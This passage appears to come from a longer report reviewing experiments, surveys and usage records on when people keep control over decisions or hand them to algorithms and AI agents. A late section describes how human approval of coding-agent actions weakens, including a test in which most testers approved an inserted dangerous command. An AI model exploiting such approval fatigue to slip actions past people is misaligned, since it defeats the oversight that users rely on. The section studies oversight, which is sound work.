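People may also give up a decision because they doubt they can make it well. DeCaro, DeCaro and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Formalizing the fundamental Faustian bargain*. In their experiment, 77 American students drew cards worth $1 to $9 and received their average earnings. In half the trials, an automated manager let them choose which of four decks to draw from. In the other half, a second manager ordered them to use a particular deck and made them repeat the trial if they disobeyed.

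In the easy version of the game, students had to find the best deck. In the hard version, they had to discover a nine-step sequence of decks, and none of them succeeded. After each version, they said which manager they would rather work with if they played it again:

| | Easy version | Hard version |
|---|---|---|
| Average payoff when choosing | $6.13 | $3.84 |
| Average payoff under orders | $5.71 | $5.71 |
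| Preferred the manager who let them choose | 84% | 43% |

Money could explain most of this pattern, since students usually preferred the manager who earned them more. It does not explain why 43 percent still wanted to choose in the hard version, where choosing paid about a third less. But their answers did not affect their pay, because they did not play again. Some may also have wanted to avoid a manager who told them, "Always do as I say".

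DeCaro and colleagues think that losses draw people's attention to money and away from freedom. Their statistical model of this idea closely reproduced the students' preferences. But it fit only slightly better than a simpler model, in which people's liking for choice stays constant, on one standard measure, and worse on a stricter one. The students may have cared about freedom just as much in the hard version but found it too expensive.

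An earlier experiment by the same team, from 2020, supports the idea that people will give up only so much money for choice. The manager who allowed choice always offered less than the one who gave orders. When the difference was only $1, as with offers of $8 and $9, 64 percent of participants preferred the manager who allowed choice. When the offers were $1 and $9, 93 percent preferred the manager who gave orders.

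DeCaro and colleagues compare the students' decision to citizens accepting coercive leaders in return for security. The comparison leaves out the important risk that people who give up freedom to a government may be unable to take it back if the government stops protecting them. The students had no reason to fear that the manager would start working against them.

### A say without the final decision

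Most of these experiments offered people a decision or no decision. In medicine, a patient can also hear the options and give an opinion before the doctor decides. Wendy Levinson and colleagues (2005) used a national survey of 2,765 American adults to find out what people wanted:

- 96 percent preferred their doctor to offer them choices and ask their opinion.
- 52 percent preferred to leave the final decision to the doctor.

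Only 4 percent did not want to hear about choices, so at least 48 percent must have wanted both. Asking people only whether they wanted "control" over their treatment would not have revealed this combination.

The answers do not show how strongly people felt. Many respondents were healthy, and might have answered differently if they had been diagnosed with an illness. Some people also tend to agree with whatever statement they read, which could have inflated both percentages.

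The research on bereaved parents supports the distinction, though. Parents in both countries clearly wanted information, however they felt about deciding. In the first vignette experiment, having the doctors decide made students feel better only if the doctors also explained the alternative. Students who heard about just one option felt as bad as those who had to decide.

People want a say partly because it can lead to better decisions. A doctor who asks may learn that a patient would accept more pain to think more clearly, and can then choose a better treatment. Information also lets patients check that the doctor has considered the alternatives.

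Some people might also give up money to have a say. DeCaro and colleagues cite a 2006 study by Tyler in which retirees compared two imaginary retirement plans. One offered average returns and an adviser who consulted them, and the other offered above-average returns but no special consultation. Sixty-two percent preferred the plan with consultation. They may have wanted to influence the plan, but they may also have liked the adviser's kindness or trusted a person who listened.

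Experiments that measure the monetary value people place on making a decision rarely offer the middle option of stating a preference and letting someone else decide. In the project game, principals who handed over the decision could not tell the agent which project they preferred. Part of their control premium may therefore reflect how much they valued having a say.

The woman with the pension has more options than that principal. Her adviser could ask when she wants to retire, leave out tobacco shares and explain why he recommends one fund over another. If those are her reasons for wanting to keep the decision, she can let him choose and still expect close to $440,000.

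## Experiments on keeping control over algorithms and AI

A client who tells her adviser what she wants and lets him choose has a say but not the final decision. With an algorithm or AI, she can let it answer first and keep the power to change or reject that answer, which is called an override. Researchers have tested whether people who won't hand a decision to a machine will use one they can override.

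### Adjusting a forecast

Algorithm aversion is reluctance to use an algorithm that performs better than the human alternative. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey found in 2015 that people avoid an algorithm more after seeing it make a mistake, even if they have also seen that it makes smaller mistakes than people do. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2018), they tested a possible remedy.

In their first experiment, students and others in a university laboratory estimated how 20 real high-school students had ranked on a maths test, using nine facts about each student. Participants could earn up to $5 for accuracy. A statistical model had estimated the same rankings, and participants knew its estimates were off by 17.5 percentile points on average. Most participants chose beforehand whether the model's estimates or their own would count. Some could only use the model's estimates unchanged, some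 could adjust each one by up to 10 points, and some could replace 10 of the 20 with any number.

Two larger experiments took place online. The working paper gives these shares of people who chose to use the model:

| Task | Fixed model | Small change to every forecast | Any change to 10 of the 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test scores, in the laboratory | 32% | 76% (up to 10 points) | 73% |
| Ranking US states by air passengers | 47% | 75% (up to 5 ranks) | 77% |
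| Test scores, online | 47% | 71% (10 points), 71% (5 points), 68% (2 points) | |

In the last experiment, people were about as willing to use the model when they could move its estimates by 2 points as when they could move them by 10. Every five points of average error cost a participant ten cents, so moving every estimate 2 points in the right direction would have gained them only about four cents.

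The reason so many people refused the fixed model is less clear. They knew its average error but not their own, and many probably overestimated their accuracy. A fourth experiment had two rounds of forecasts. At the end, people who had to use the fixed model in the first round thought their own errors were smaller than the model's. But participants who relied on their own estimates in the second round were wrong by 24.5 points on average, compared with 18.2 for those who used the model unchanged.

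The first three experiments also required people who chose the fixed model to enter 20 estimates of their own, even though these had no effect. The right to adjust made that work count, and some people may have wanted this more than they wanted control.

### Replications and a contrary finding

*Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency* (Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues, 2025) reports much the same effect with a different task, predicting how many bikes people would rent in a given hour. When participants could adjust the model's predictions by up to 50 bikes, 73.9 percent used the model, compared with 51.1 percent when they could not.

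About half of the 280 participants also saw graphs of how the model used the weather and the time of day. If people reject a model because they don't understand it, the graphs should have made them more willing to use it. The graphs made no significant difference (63.9 percent with them, 60.2 percent without). But participants may have barely looked at them, and the sample was too small to detect a modest effect.

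The right to adjust may have had some instrumental value in this task. Sixty-eight participants predicted more accurately than the model, and 67 of them had access to its predictions. Some may have been lucky, since each person made only 20 predictions, but others may have noticed cases that the model predicted badly.

Cheng and Chouldechova (2023), in a paper also called *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, only partly confirmed the original result. They compared control over how people use a model's predictions with control over how the model is built. Letting people pick the algorithm that trained the model made them less averse to it, but letting them change its inputs did not. People with both kinds of control were no less averse than people with one. This pattern is hard to explain, because changing the inputs should have helped if any involvement were enough, and picking the training algorithm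 should not have helped if people mainly wanted to correct the model's answers.

In *Algorithm appreciation*, Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) found that people preferred algorithmic to human judgement. This is compatible with algorithm aversion, because someone who receives advice can still ignore it. The woman with the pension might trust an algorithm's advice more than her adviser's and still refuse to let either of them pick her fund.

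### Bargaining with an AI adviser, coach or delegate

*Choose Your Agent* (Zhu, Thain and colleagues, 2026) compared three uses of a language model in a bargaining game with 243 people: suggesting what to do, commenting on a plan and acting by itself.

Participants played in groups of three. Each player had chips of several colours and knew what each colour was worth to her, but not what it was worth to the others. Players took turns proposing trades, such as seven red chips for three green ones, and the other two accepted or declined. Players earned more money the more the total value of their chips rose.

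Every group played three games, in random order, with a different kind of help in each:

- The Advisor suggested an offer or a reply, which the player could use, change or ignore.
- The Coach commented on an offer or reply that the player had already drafted.
- The Delegate made the offer or reply itself. The player could read its reasons but could not stop it.

The same model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, provided all three kinds of help, and players could do without it on any turn. Afterwards they said which kind they would want if they played again. Zhu and colleagues measured each group's gains as a percentage of the most it could have gained, and compared them with the gains of earlier groups that had no AI:

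| | Would want it again | Change in group gains |
|---|---|---|
| Advisor | 44.0% | +0.6 points |
| Coach | 15.2% | +2.6 points |
| Delegate | 19.3% | +8.4 points |
| No AI | 21.4% | |

More than twice as many people wanted the Advisor as the Delegate, although the Advisor hardly helped their groups. The paper's abstract describes only the Delegate's effect on group gains as significant. That effect is significant on its own (p = 0.033), but not after correcting for three comparisons (p = 0.10). The gain for individual players was also uncertain.

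The 8.4-point estimate may also be too high. The earlier groups without AI achieved 53.7 percent of the possible gains, so the Delegate groups achieved about 62 percent. But groups made up entirely of AI agents achieved only 59.5 percent in simulated games. Players in the Delegate games let the AI make about half of their offers and a quarter of their replies, so it would be surprising if they did better than the all-AI groups. Chance, or some difference between the Delegate groups and the earlier ones, could have inflated the estimate.

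### How players changed the AI's offers

Zhu and colleagues attribute the Delegate's advantage to what they call a human filter. The AI tended to propose larger trades than people did, about 12 or 13 chips compared with 10. Players who asked the Advisor for an offer changed it 29 percent of the time, making the trade smaller in 49 percent of those changes and larger in 37 percent. Only 30.5 percent of players revised an offer after hearing from the Coach. When replying to someone else's offer, they kept their original answer 96 percent of the time.

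Making a trade smaller can reduce the total gain. Suppose each red chip is worth 10 cents more to Ben than to Ana, and each green chip is worth 10 cents more to Ana than to Ben. If Ana gives Ben six red chips for six green ones, together they gain $1.20. If she cautiously trades only four of each, they gain 80 cents.

But edits like this probably explain little of the difference between the Advisor and the Delegate. The average joint gain from each accepted trade, in the game's units, was:

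| | Offers made with the AI | Offers made without it |
|---|---|---|
| Advisor games | 3.20 | 2.68 |
| Coach games | 2.90 | 2.75 |
| Delegate games | 3.29 | 3.11 |

Offers made with the Advisor were worth almost as much as the Delegate's, even after players had edited them. Raising them to the Delegate's level would close less than a fifth of the gap in average trade value between the Advisor games and the Delegate games. Most of the gap comes from offers that players made without help, which were much better in the Delegate games.

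Zhu and colleagues suggest that the Delegate's offers improved everyone's bargaining. They also acknowledge that good bargainers may have been especially likely to play for themselves when the only alternative was an AI they could not correct. In that case, part of the Delegate's apparent benefit came from people who did not use it.

### Why players preferred the Advisor

Zhu and colleagues interpreted the preference for the Advisor as a control premium only after seeing the results. They did not measure how much players valued control, and nobody gave up money to get the Advisor. Players answered a question about a future game that never took place.

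Many of those who preferred the Advisor mentioned control, but they could have wanted it for practical reasons. The instructions deliberately left out how well the AI played, so it made sense to check its offers before sending them. Players who trusted AI more before the game also used it more. Others may have thought even swaps were fair and edited the AI's offers to get them, even if it meant earning less.

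Zhu and colleagues consider algorithm aversion the simplest explanation, but that term mostly names the behaviour without explaining it. They also cite self-determination theory and suggest that the Delegate could reduce a player's sense of autonomy. But as Deci and Ryan define autonomy, a player who gladly let the Delegate act would keep hers. One player who preferred the Delegate wrote, "I prefer that someone else make the decision."

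Overconfidence does not seem to explain why some players wanted no AI at all. Before the games, these players were less confident than every other group that they would play well (3.63 out of 5, compared with at least 4.00).

### Choosing how an AI teammate behaves

In *Controllable Complementarity*, McDonald and Gonzalez (2025) studied people setting an AI's behavior in advance rather than overriding its answers afterward. Their 116 participants cooked soup in a video game with an AI partner and earned a bonus for every dish delivered. The same AI played three kinds of partner. Players could adjust the settings of one, for example to encourage it to deliver dishes or discourage it from putting onions in the pot. They could see but not change another's settings, and could not see the third's. After playing three rounds with each, most wanted the partner they could control for the final round.

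The partners did not always score equally well, so McDonald and Gonzalez used statistics to estimate how players would rate them at the same score. On a 21-step scale, players found the controllable partner 0.83 steps more enjoyable and 0.94 steps more effective than the one with fixed, visible settings.

Players' higher rating of the controllable partner's effectiveness makes their preference for it harder to interpret. If they thought it was better than its score suggested, they may have picked it for the last round to earn more. It may also have been easier to work with, because players could set it to do the jobs they didn't want.

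The experiment helps separate control from predictability, which Schulz's retirement-home study could not clearly do. Players found the two partners with visible settings equally predictable but preferred the one they could control. They also liked a partner more when it seemed to follow its settings, and this made a bigger difference when they had chosen the settings themselves.

### Written instructions or past choices

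People can also guide an AI and then let it act alone, either by writing instructions or by letting it learn from their past choices. *Should I State or Should I Show?* (Ellis and Huang, 2026) compares these two methods in an experiment that 296 people completed, and analyses data from 267 of them. Participants made 13 choices, each between two lotteries, and then wrote instructions for an AI that would choose for them in new, similar lotteries. One AI agent received only their instructions, and another received only their 13 choices. Participants later made their own choices in the new lotteries.

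The agent given past choices picked the same lottery as the participant 74 percent of the time, compared with 71 percent for the agent given instructions and 65 percent for an AI given no information about the participant. Two well-chosen past choices were as useful as the instructions, apparently because people found it hard to put their preferences into words. The woman with the pension, for example, might tell an AI to keep her savings safe without explaining that she would accept some risk to retire at 58.

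Participants also chose which of the two agents would act for them, and 82 percent picked the one they expected to do at least as well as the other. If people valued directing an AI in their own words, some should have picked the agent with the instructions even though they expected it to do worse. At most 18 percent gave up expected accuracy, and they may have done so for reasons other than wanting to direct the AI.

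This is only weak evidence against a taste for control. Participants stated their expectations after picking an agent, so they may have adjusted them to fit their choice. They also could not refuse both agents and make the decision themselves. Their expectations were often wrong. When one agent did better, only 56 percent had picked it, which is not significantly more than half.

### Paying to avoid losing an option

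Some electricity companies pay households for permission to switch off their air conditioners or water heaters when power is short. A 2016 industry report on 32 such programmes found that only 9.4 percent of households took part on average. Households may decline because they dislike being controlled, but surveys and focus groups also find that they distrust energy companies.

Korting (2019), in *Taking a Load Off*, used word puzzles in place of home electricity use to study control separately from distrust. In the laboratory version, 180 Cornell University students earned $1 for each word they found in a grid. They had 30 seconds but could sometimes buy another 30, which stood in for air conditioning. On average, students were willing to pay $2.66 for the extra time.

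Korting then offered a gamble. In the basic version, students had an 80 percent chance of being able to buy the extra time for $1.25 and a 20 percent chance of not being able to buy it at all. They named the highest flat fee they would rather face than this gamble. For a student who values the extra time at $2.66, being unable to buy it is as bad as having to pay $2.66 for it. If she cares only about average earnings, the highest fee she should accept is:

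0.8 × $1.25 + 0.2 × $2.66 = $1.53

If she accepts a fee of $1.80 instead, she pays 27 cents, or about 18 percent, to avoid the risk of losing the option. After allowing for people's tendency to overweight small chances, Korting found an average premium of 17.2 percent. The premium rose to 32 percent when the chance of losing the option doubled. Korting's most cautious estimate for the basic version was 9 percent.

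No other person or machine took over the decision, and students knew exactly what would happen if they lost it, so distrust cannot explain the premium. But students may have valued the option instrumentally, in case they changed their minds.

To check, Korting offered a second gamble, in which students could still buy the extra time after an unlucky draw, but at a higher price. If that price was more than a student would pay, both gambles led to the same result. The only difference was that she turned down the extra time herself in the second gamble and had no choice in the first. A student who valued making that choice should have preferred the second gamble.

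When Korting asked students to imagine a price two cents above the most they would pay, 70 percent preferred that gamble. Many said they wanted to keep the option open, and some thought it less risky. But in the decisions that could affect their pay, the preference faded quickly once the price rose clearly above what the extra time was worth to them. Korting concludes that the students' reasons fit with overestimating what the option was worth. That would be a mistake about outcomes, and people might pay less if someone pointed it out.

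### Distrust, rare errors and accountability

Someone who doesn't value control for its own sake could still want to be able to override an AI, for at least three reasons. She may doubt that the AI performs better than she does. She may accept that it performs better on average but fear that it will occasionally make a terrible mistake. Or she may have to answer to other people for the result.

Fear of rare errors can make an override valuable even if the person hardly ever uses it. Suppose an AI would leave the woman with $444,000 in 99 cases out of 100, but a fault would leave her with $44,000 in the other. Her average is still $440,000. An override she used only to prevent the fault would be worth $4,000 on average, and more if she is cautious. The power to move only 2 percent of the fund would hardly protect her from the fault.

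The experiments deal with these reasons to different degrees:

| | Doubts about the AI or algorithm | Fear of rare, large errors |
|---|---|---|
| Dietvorst and colleagues | Participants know the model's average error, but not their own | Compares small changes with complete overrides |
| Bohlen and colleagues | Some participants see how the model works | Not tested |
| Zhu and colleagues | Participants do not know how well the AI plays | Not tested |
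| McDonald and Gonzalez | Statistical adjustment for the score | Not tested |
| Korting | Nobody else takes over the decision | Students know what losing the option means |

Dietvorst and colleagues provide the best evidence on whether people refuse models because they fear rare, large errors, although they did not set out to test this. In their first two experiments, some people could replace half of the model's forecasts, so they could have corrected its worst mistakes. Others could make only small changes. If fear of large errors had been the main reason for refusing the model, more people should have used it when they could replace forecasts. In both experiments, almost the same share of each group used the model. But a badly wrong forecast cost participants little, and they might have cared more about being able to replace forecasts if their savings had been at stake.

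Korting's design rules out distrust as an explanation most thoroughly. The earlier experiment with shapes and algorithms rules out doubts about a machine's accuracy better than any machine experiment in this section, because participants could see each algorithm's success rate.

As in the project game, participants in these experiments had nobody to answer to, so we can't tell from the results how much the fear of blame adds to people's desire for control outside the laboratory. Zhu and colleagues point out that an employee who lets an AI negotiate could be held responsible for a mistake she never saw. An experimenter could test the effect of accountability by telling half the participants that they will have to explain their results to a supervisor.

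### When a little control is enough

*Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* concludes, in the abstract of its published version, that participants wanted some control over the forecasts, but not necessarily more of it. If this is right, people may mind having no say much more than having a small one. Korting's results are compatible with this, since students paid more when they were more likely to lose the option altogether.

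However, the evidence for this conclusion is limited. Each participant saw only one limit and may not have realised that 2 points was a small adjustment. Most people would probably pick the 10-point limit if they saw both. With about 200 people per group, the experiment could also have missed a real difference of around ten percentage points.

If a small power to adjust is enough, people could keep most of what they value about control while losing little. In the fourth experiment, people who could adjust forecasts by up to 10 points were about as satisfied as people who could change them freely. In the next round, those who chose limited adjustments were also more accurate, with an average error of 17.9 points, compared with 20.3 for those who chose unlimited ones. The woman with the pension might let an AI manage 98 percent of her savings and pick investments for the rest herself. If her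 picks did as badly as before, this would cost her about $800 instead of $40,000.

The same result means people's satisfaction is a poor guide to how much control they have. A company could win customers over by letting them make an adjustment that changes almost nothing, while its algorithm makes every decision that matters. Those customers would be much like a manager who approves options that an AI has selected and framed.

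Having a little control may also make people more willing to give up further control. After the first round of the fourth experiment, participants chose how to make their next ten forecasts. Of those who had been able to adjust the model's forecasts, 30 percent chose to use the model without changes, compared with 12 percent of those who had been required to use the fixed model. At the end of the experiment, people who had adjusted forecasts in the first round also had more confidence in the model than in themselves, perhaps because they had learned how hard the task was. Reactance could also explain part of the difference in choices, since people who had been required to use the fixed model may have wanted to avoid it afterward.

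## Surveys and usage records on handing tasks to AI agents

The experiments on algorithms and AI used short tasks with small rewards. Researchers have also asked people which parts of their own lives and jobs they would hand to an AI agent, a system that can take actions such as booking a flight or running code. Usage records show how much freedom people give the agents they already use.

### Which tasks people would hand over

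Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026), in *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, surveyed 289 American adults who had used AI. The researchers wrote 45 tasks covering nine areas of life, and each participant considered one random task from each area. For each task, participants imagined an AI that could do all of it and said how much they would want the AI to do, from 0 (none) to 4 (all of it).

| Area | One of the five tasks | Average |
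|---|---|---|
| Travel | Booking flights and hotels | 2.40 |
| Communication | Scheduling appointments | 2.37 |
| Learning | Practising a language | 2.26 |
| Household | Finding recipes | 2.09 |
| Personal finance | Tracking a budget | 2.07 |
| Workplace | Reviewing job applicants | 1.96 |
| Physical health | Planning workouts | 1.95 |
| Creative work | Editing videos | 1.93 |
| Mental health | Keeping a journal | 1.51 |

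Most answers fell between the extremes. People wanted the AI to do everything in 15 percent of cases and nothing in 16 percent. They were more divided on personal finance than its average suggests, with 17 percent wanting to hand over the entire task and 19 percent none of it.

These scores are about work, which does not always involve a decision. Someone who lets an AI translate a letter gives up almost no decisions, while someone who lets it review job applicants may give up an important one.

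Wheeler and colleagues also estimated how several factors related to the amount of automation people wanted, with the other factors held constant. Their estimates imply these differences between people who gave the lowest and highest possible ratings:

| Factor | Difference in automation wanted (0 to 4 scale) |
|---|---|
| Trust in the AI agent | +1.9 |
| Wanting the AI to lead when working with a person | +0.8 |
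| Expecting to save money | +0.3 |
| Having used AI for the task before (yes or no) | +0.2 |
| Worry that life would become less fulfilling | −0.3 |

Trust mattered most by far, which suggests that many people keep tasks because they doubt the AI would do them well. Prior use is harder to interpret because using AI for a task may make people more comfortable handing it over, but people who wanted to hand it over were also more likely to have tried using AI for it.

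### Letting the AI work and keeping the final say

People can give a task to an AI and still keep the right to decide. Wheeler and colleagues call this bounded autonomy and found it in people's descriptions of how they wanted the AI to do a task. One participant wanted an AI to find appointment times but "ask for my approval before confirming any appointment".

In 66 percent of 2,156 usable descriptions, people asked the AI to help or work alongside them. In 48 percent they asked it to carry out the task, and in 26 percent they asked for both. Only 8.8 percent, or about 190, explicitly kept a right to review, approve or override what the AI did. This is weak evidence that people generally want to keep the final say. But they were asked how the AI should perform the task, with no mention of approval, so some may have taken their final say for granted. A direct question, like the one in the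 American survey about medical decisions, would have settled this.

Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, asked more directly about different degrees of control. Their 121 participants, from the US and the UK, read three chatbots' advice on eight everyday dilemmas, such as whether to take a promotion or keep more time for one's children. They then considered new tasks and picked which chatbot, if any, they would use. They picked none 12 percent of the time when the chatbot would only give advice, and 38 percent of the time when it would act on their behalf.

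One of the three chatbots had always recommended the option that best fitted the participant's own values, and its reasons fitted those values too, so a clash of values cannot fully explain the refusals. But participants had only seen the chatbots give advice, and had no evidence that any could do a task well. They may just have wanted to check the AI's work, like the bargaining players who preferred the Advisor to the Delegate.

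### Workers, experts and the need for people

In *Future of Work with AI Agents*, Shao, Zope and colleagues (2025) asked 1,500 American workers about 844 tasks from their own occupations. For 46.1 percent of the tasks, workers were on average positive about automation, even after the survey prompted them to think about losing their jobs and how much they enjoyed the work. The most common reason they gave for wanting a task automated was to free up time for more valuable work.

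Workers and 52 AI experts also rated how much human involvement each task required, on a five-point scale from none to essential. Workers gave the higher rating for 47.5 percent of the tasks and the two groups agreed on 26.9 percent, which leaves 25.6 percent where experts gave the higher rating.

Shao and colleagues conclude that workers generally prefer more human agency than experts consider technically necessary. However, the survey asked workers how much collaboration with the AI "would be needed to complete this task effectively", and someone who would love to hand over a task could still answer that it needs a person. The gap may exist because workers trusted AI less than the experts did, or because they knew of difficulties in their jobs that the experts had missed.

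Workers' spoken answers also point to distrust. When Shao and colleagues asked how they imagined using AI at work, 28 percent expressed fears or other negative feelings. Of these workers, 45 percent mentioned a lack of trust in AI's accuracy or ability, 23 percent feared losing their jobs, and 16.3 percent said that AI lacked human qualities. The last group included people who wanted to keep control over decisions. It made up less than 5 percent of all participants, though the question had not asked about control.

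Workers answered in the first five months of 2025, when agents were much less capable than they are now. If their ratings mainly reflected doubts about AI's abilities, the ratings should fall as people see agents succeed, but that success would give workers no reason to want less control if they like it for its own sake.

### Wanting more control over AI

In June 2025, the Pew Research Center surveyed 5,023 American adults about AI. Sixty-one percent said they wanted more control over how AI is used in their lives, up from 55 percent a year earlier (Kennedy, Yam and colleagues, 2025, *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society*). Only 17 percent were comfortable with the control they had, and most of the rest were unsure.

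In the same survey, 73 percent would let AI help with daily activities at least a little, though only 13 percent would let it help a lot. At least 34 percent must have wanted both AI's help and more control over it. These wishes are compatible, since someone might let an AI plan her holidays but object when an employer uses one to screen her job application. The 61 percent who wanted more control may largely have been reacting to uses of AI they never agreed to, as 57 percent of respondents felt they had little or no control over whether AI is used in their lives.

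Americans may also be unusually wary of AI. Faverio and Kikuchi (2026), in *Key findings about how Americans view artificial intelligence*, report that half of American adults are more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, and that concern is lower in many of the 24 other countries Pew compared. People who are less concerned about AI may still want just as much control over it, but the preference for making one's own choices also differed widely between the nine countries that Freundt and Herz studied. The American percentages are therefore a poor guide to the rest of the world.

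People also use AI while worrying about it. Pew Research Center (2026) surveyed another 5,119 American adults in February 2026. According to The Next Web's *Half of Americans now use AI chatbots*, 49 percent used chatbots and 40 percent thought AI would harm society. Using chatbots while expecting AI to harm society is not inconsistent, because one person giving them up hardly changes what happens to society.

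### How programmers supervise their agents

The best records of behaviour come from coding agents, which write and run code for programmers. An agent may ask for permission before each action, such as deleting a file. Users who tire of this can turn on automatic approval and interrupt the agent if something goes wrong.

In *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, Anthropic (2026) analysed how people used its coding agent, Claude Code. A "turn" is the stretch of work an agent does before it stops or the user interrupts it.

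| | New users | Experienced users |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions with full automatic approval | about 20% | over 40% |
| Turns the user interrupts | 5% | about 9% |

The Decoder, a technology news site, puts the experienced users in the first row at roughly 750 sessions.

Anthropic interprets the two trends as a change in how people supervise. A new user can stop a bad action by refusing permission, but a user with automatic approval has to interrupt the agent. More interruptions therefore suggest that many people who stop approving each action continue to watch, but they don't mean that experienced users want more control than beginners.

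Some of the change may come from which users stay. Suppose 100 people try an agent, and 20 of them always use automatic approval while the other 80 never do. If all 20 keep using the agent but only 30 of the 80 do, the share who approve automatically rises from 20 percent of new users to 40 percent of experienced ones, although nobody has changed their habits.

Between August and December, the agent's success rate on Anthropic staff's hardest tasks doubled, and the staff's interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. This would make sense if they had intervened mainly to fix problems.

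*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) covers almost 18,000 coding-agent sessions from programmers who had agreed to publish their logs. The agents came from several companies, though about 69 percent of the data came from Claude Code. Over eight months, the share of sessions in which virtually all the code programmers kept was written by the agent rose from under 20 percent to over 50 percent.

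Programmers interrupted the agent in 4.5 percent of turns, close to Anthropic's figure for new users. After about 46 percent of turns, they corrected the agent, rejected its work or reported a failure. They did so about as often when the agent wrote all the code as when they wrote some themselves, so handing over the writing did not mean accepting whatever the agent wrote. But a programmer who reports a crash wants a working program, and may not care who decides how to fix it.

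### Approving without looking

Being able to approve an action gives people little control if they do not read what they approve. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97 percent of requests for individual actions but rejected 39 percent of the plans the agent presented.

This resembles bounded autonomy more closely than most of the survey answers do. Programmers seem to care about what the agent sets out to do and leave most of the steps to it. They also have a practical reason to check plans, because a plan can be based on a misunderstanding of what they want, while most individual steps are routine.

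To test whether people notice a dangerous request, Anthropic also hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6 percent of the testers refused it. The share fell from about 17 percent early in a session to about 5 percent after 50 or more requests. The testers had no projects at risk, so programmers may be more careful with their own code. Anthropic also published the result to justify approving actions automatically. Still, the decline suggests that asking for approval more often can leave people with less control.

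A user who approves every action an agent requests may still check the finished code carefully. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) notes that researchers know little about whether developers who review an agent's code closely also examine the actions it requests.

### Why answers and behaviour differ

People can say in a survey that they want control without giving anything up for it. Wheeler and colleagues also asked what one-time price people would pay for an automated version of each task. The median answer was $10 and the highest was $200,000, but nobody had to pay the amount they named. In real work, keeping control takes time. If an agent makes 200 requests a day and each takes 15 seconds to read properly, reading them all takes 50 minutes. A programmer who switches to automatic approval may still value the final say, but not enough to spend 50 minutes a day on it.

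People may also intend to check more than they do. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) cites an eye-tracking study that found developers reviewed code differently from how they said they would.

Usage also depends on the developer's default setting. Knight First Amendment Institute's *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* argues that an agent's autonomy can be a deliberate design decision, separate from its capability. At the time of Anthropic's study of experience, Claude Code asked for approval unless users changed the setting, so people who used automatic approval had chosen it. In August 2026, Anthropic began making an automated check of each action the default for new sessions on several plans. If far more people now work without approving each action, many of them may just have kept the default.

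Other developers are making similar changes. Cursor, which makes a code editor with a built-in agent, reports that its automatic review mode interrupts the user at least once in about 7 percent of chats. This figure can't be compared with Anthropic's 5 to 9 percent, because it counts interruptions by the software. It depends mostly on how strict the automatic review is, so it is weak evidence of how much control people want.

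The surveys and the records also cover different people and tasks. Early users of coding agents probably trust AI more than most people do, although the participants in Wheeler and colleagues' survey were also keener on AI than the public, with 62 percent describing their attitude to it as positive. Software engineering made up nearly half of the agent actions that Anthropic recorded among its business customers and other developers, while Wheeler and colleagues asked mostly about everyday life. A programmer could let an agent write all her code but refuse to let it near her journal, so her survey answers could differ from her behaviour at work without contradicting it.

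### Fulfilment as a reason to keep a task

Surveys and usage records usually can't show whether people keep control for its own sake or as a means to something else. A programmer may interrupt an agent because it is about to break something or because she dislikes being left out, and the log looks the same in both cases. *Assistant or Actor?* (2026), a study of students new to AI agents, addresses this problem by examining whether dissatisfied users object to errors or to an agent exceeding its authority.

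Wheeler and colleagues came closest to measuring an intrinsic reason when they asked how worried people would be that life would become less exciting or fulfilling if an AI could fully perform a task. Among people who trusted the AI equally, those who worried more wanted less automation. But the difference in desired automation between the least and most worried people was only about a sixth of the difference between the least and most trusting.

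Shao and colleagues also found that workers were less keen to automate tasks they enjoyed. The correlation was −0.28, which corresponds to about 8 percent of the variation between tasks. Workers in arts, design and media were positive about automating only 17.1 percent of tasks. One of these workers used AI for research but said, "I create my design by myself."

People may find fulfilment in doing a task rather than in making decisions about it. Someone who loves keeping a journal would lose the writing if an AI did it, even if they still chose the topics. Wheeler and colleagues gave people who wanted little or no automation a list of reasons to choose from. The list included enjoying the task and finding it too personal to automate, but not simply wanting to decide for themselves.

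It would be better to ask people whether they would still rather choose for themselves if an AI would make exactly the choices they would have made. The woman with the pension might say yes even if she would be glad never to read another fund report. In that case, her reason could not be the money or enjoyment of the work.

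## Whether the preference for control survives reflection

Even if the woman with the pension would rather choose for herself when an AI would pick the same fund, she might change her mind if she thought about it. Her preference for control would have to pass four tests to count as her reflective attitude:

1. She knows what keeping the decision costs her.
2. She still wants to keep it after someone explains the cost and lets her reconsider.
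3. She still wants to keep it after trying both arrangements.
4. She is glad years later that she kept it.

### How far existing experiments go

Some people pass the first test. In the quiz experiment, nearly a third of participants bet on themselves at least once when the estimates on their screen favoured their partner. Dykstra, Exley and colleagues (2025) made the price of control even clearer in *When Decisions Require Consideration, People Give Up Control*. They gave online workers 18 investment problems. For each, participants could pay 25 cents to use their own choice or accept for free the choice of "Pat", another worker, who tended to make the most common choices.

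| What keeping the decision involved | Paid to keep it |
|---|---|
| Their earlier choice applied automatically | 69% |
| They had to choose again | 54% |
| They had to choose for the first time | 45% |

These participants knew what they were paying. Some probably paid because their risk preferences differed from Pat's, which would give the decision instrumental value. But that can't easily explain the drop from 69 to 54 percent, since both groups had already worked through the same problems and knew equally little about what Pat had picked. Many people apparently wanted their own choice to count, but not enough to spend a few more seconds making it again. If they had enjoyed picking, having to pick again should have made them keep more decisions.

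The evidence on the third test is mixed. The Israeli students were more eager to choose after trying both conditions, but they gave up nothing by choosing. In the bargaining game, players who had used both preferred the Advisor to the Delegate, but they played only one game with each, too few to learn which earned more. Players' own results could also have misled them. Zhu and colleagues estimate that the Delegate raised the gains of players who were not using it by 21.6 percent, because other people's AI agents made them better offers. Players who kept control in a Delegate game could therefore have done well and concluded that keeping control had not reduced their gains.

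On the fourth test, there is some evidence of regret among people who handed decisions over, but almost none on whether people who kept a decision were later glad they did. Almost no research addresses the second test. Experimenters have shown participants prices and success rates, but have rarely told them afterwards what their decisions had cost in total and asked whether they wanted to change those decisions.

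### Letting people correct their own choices

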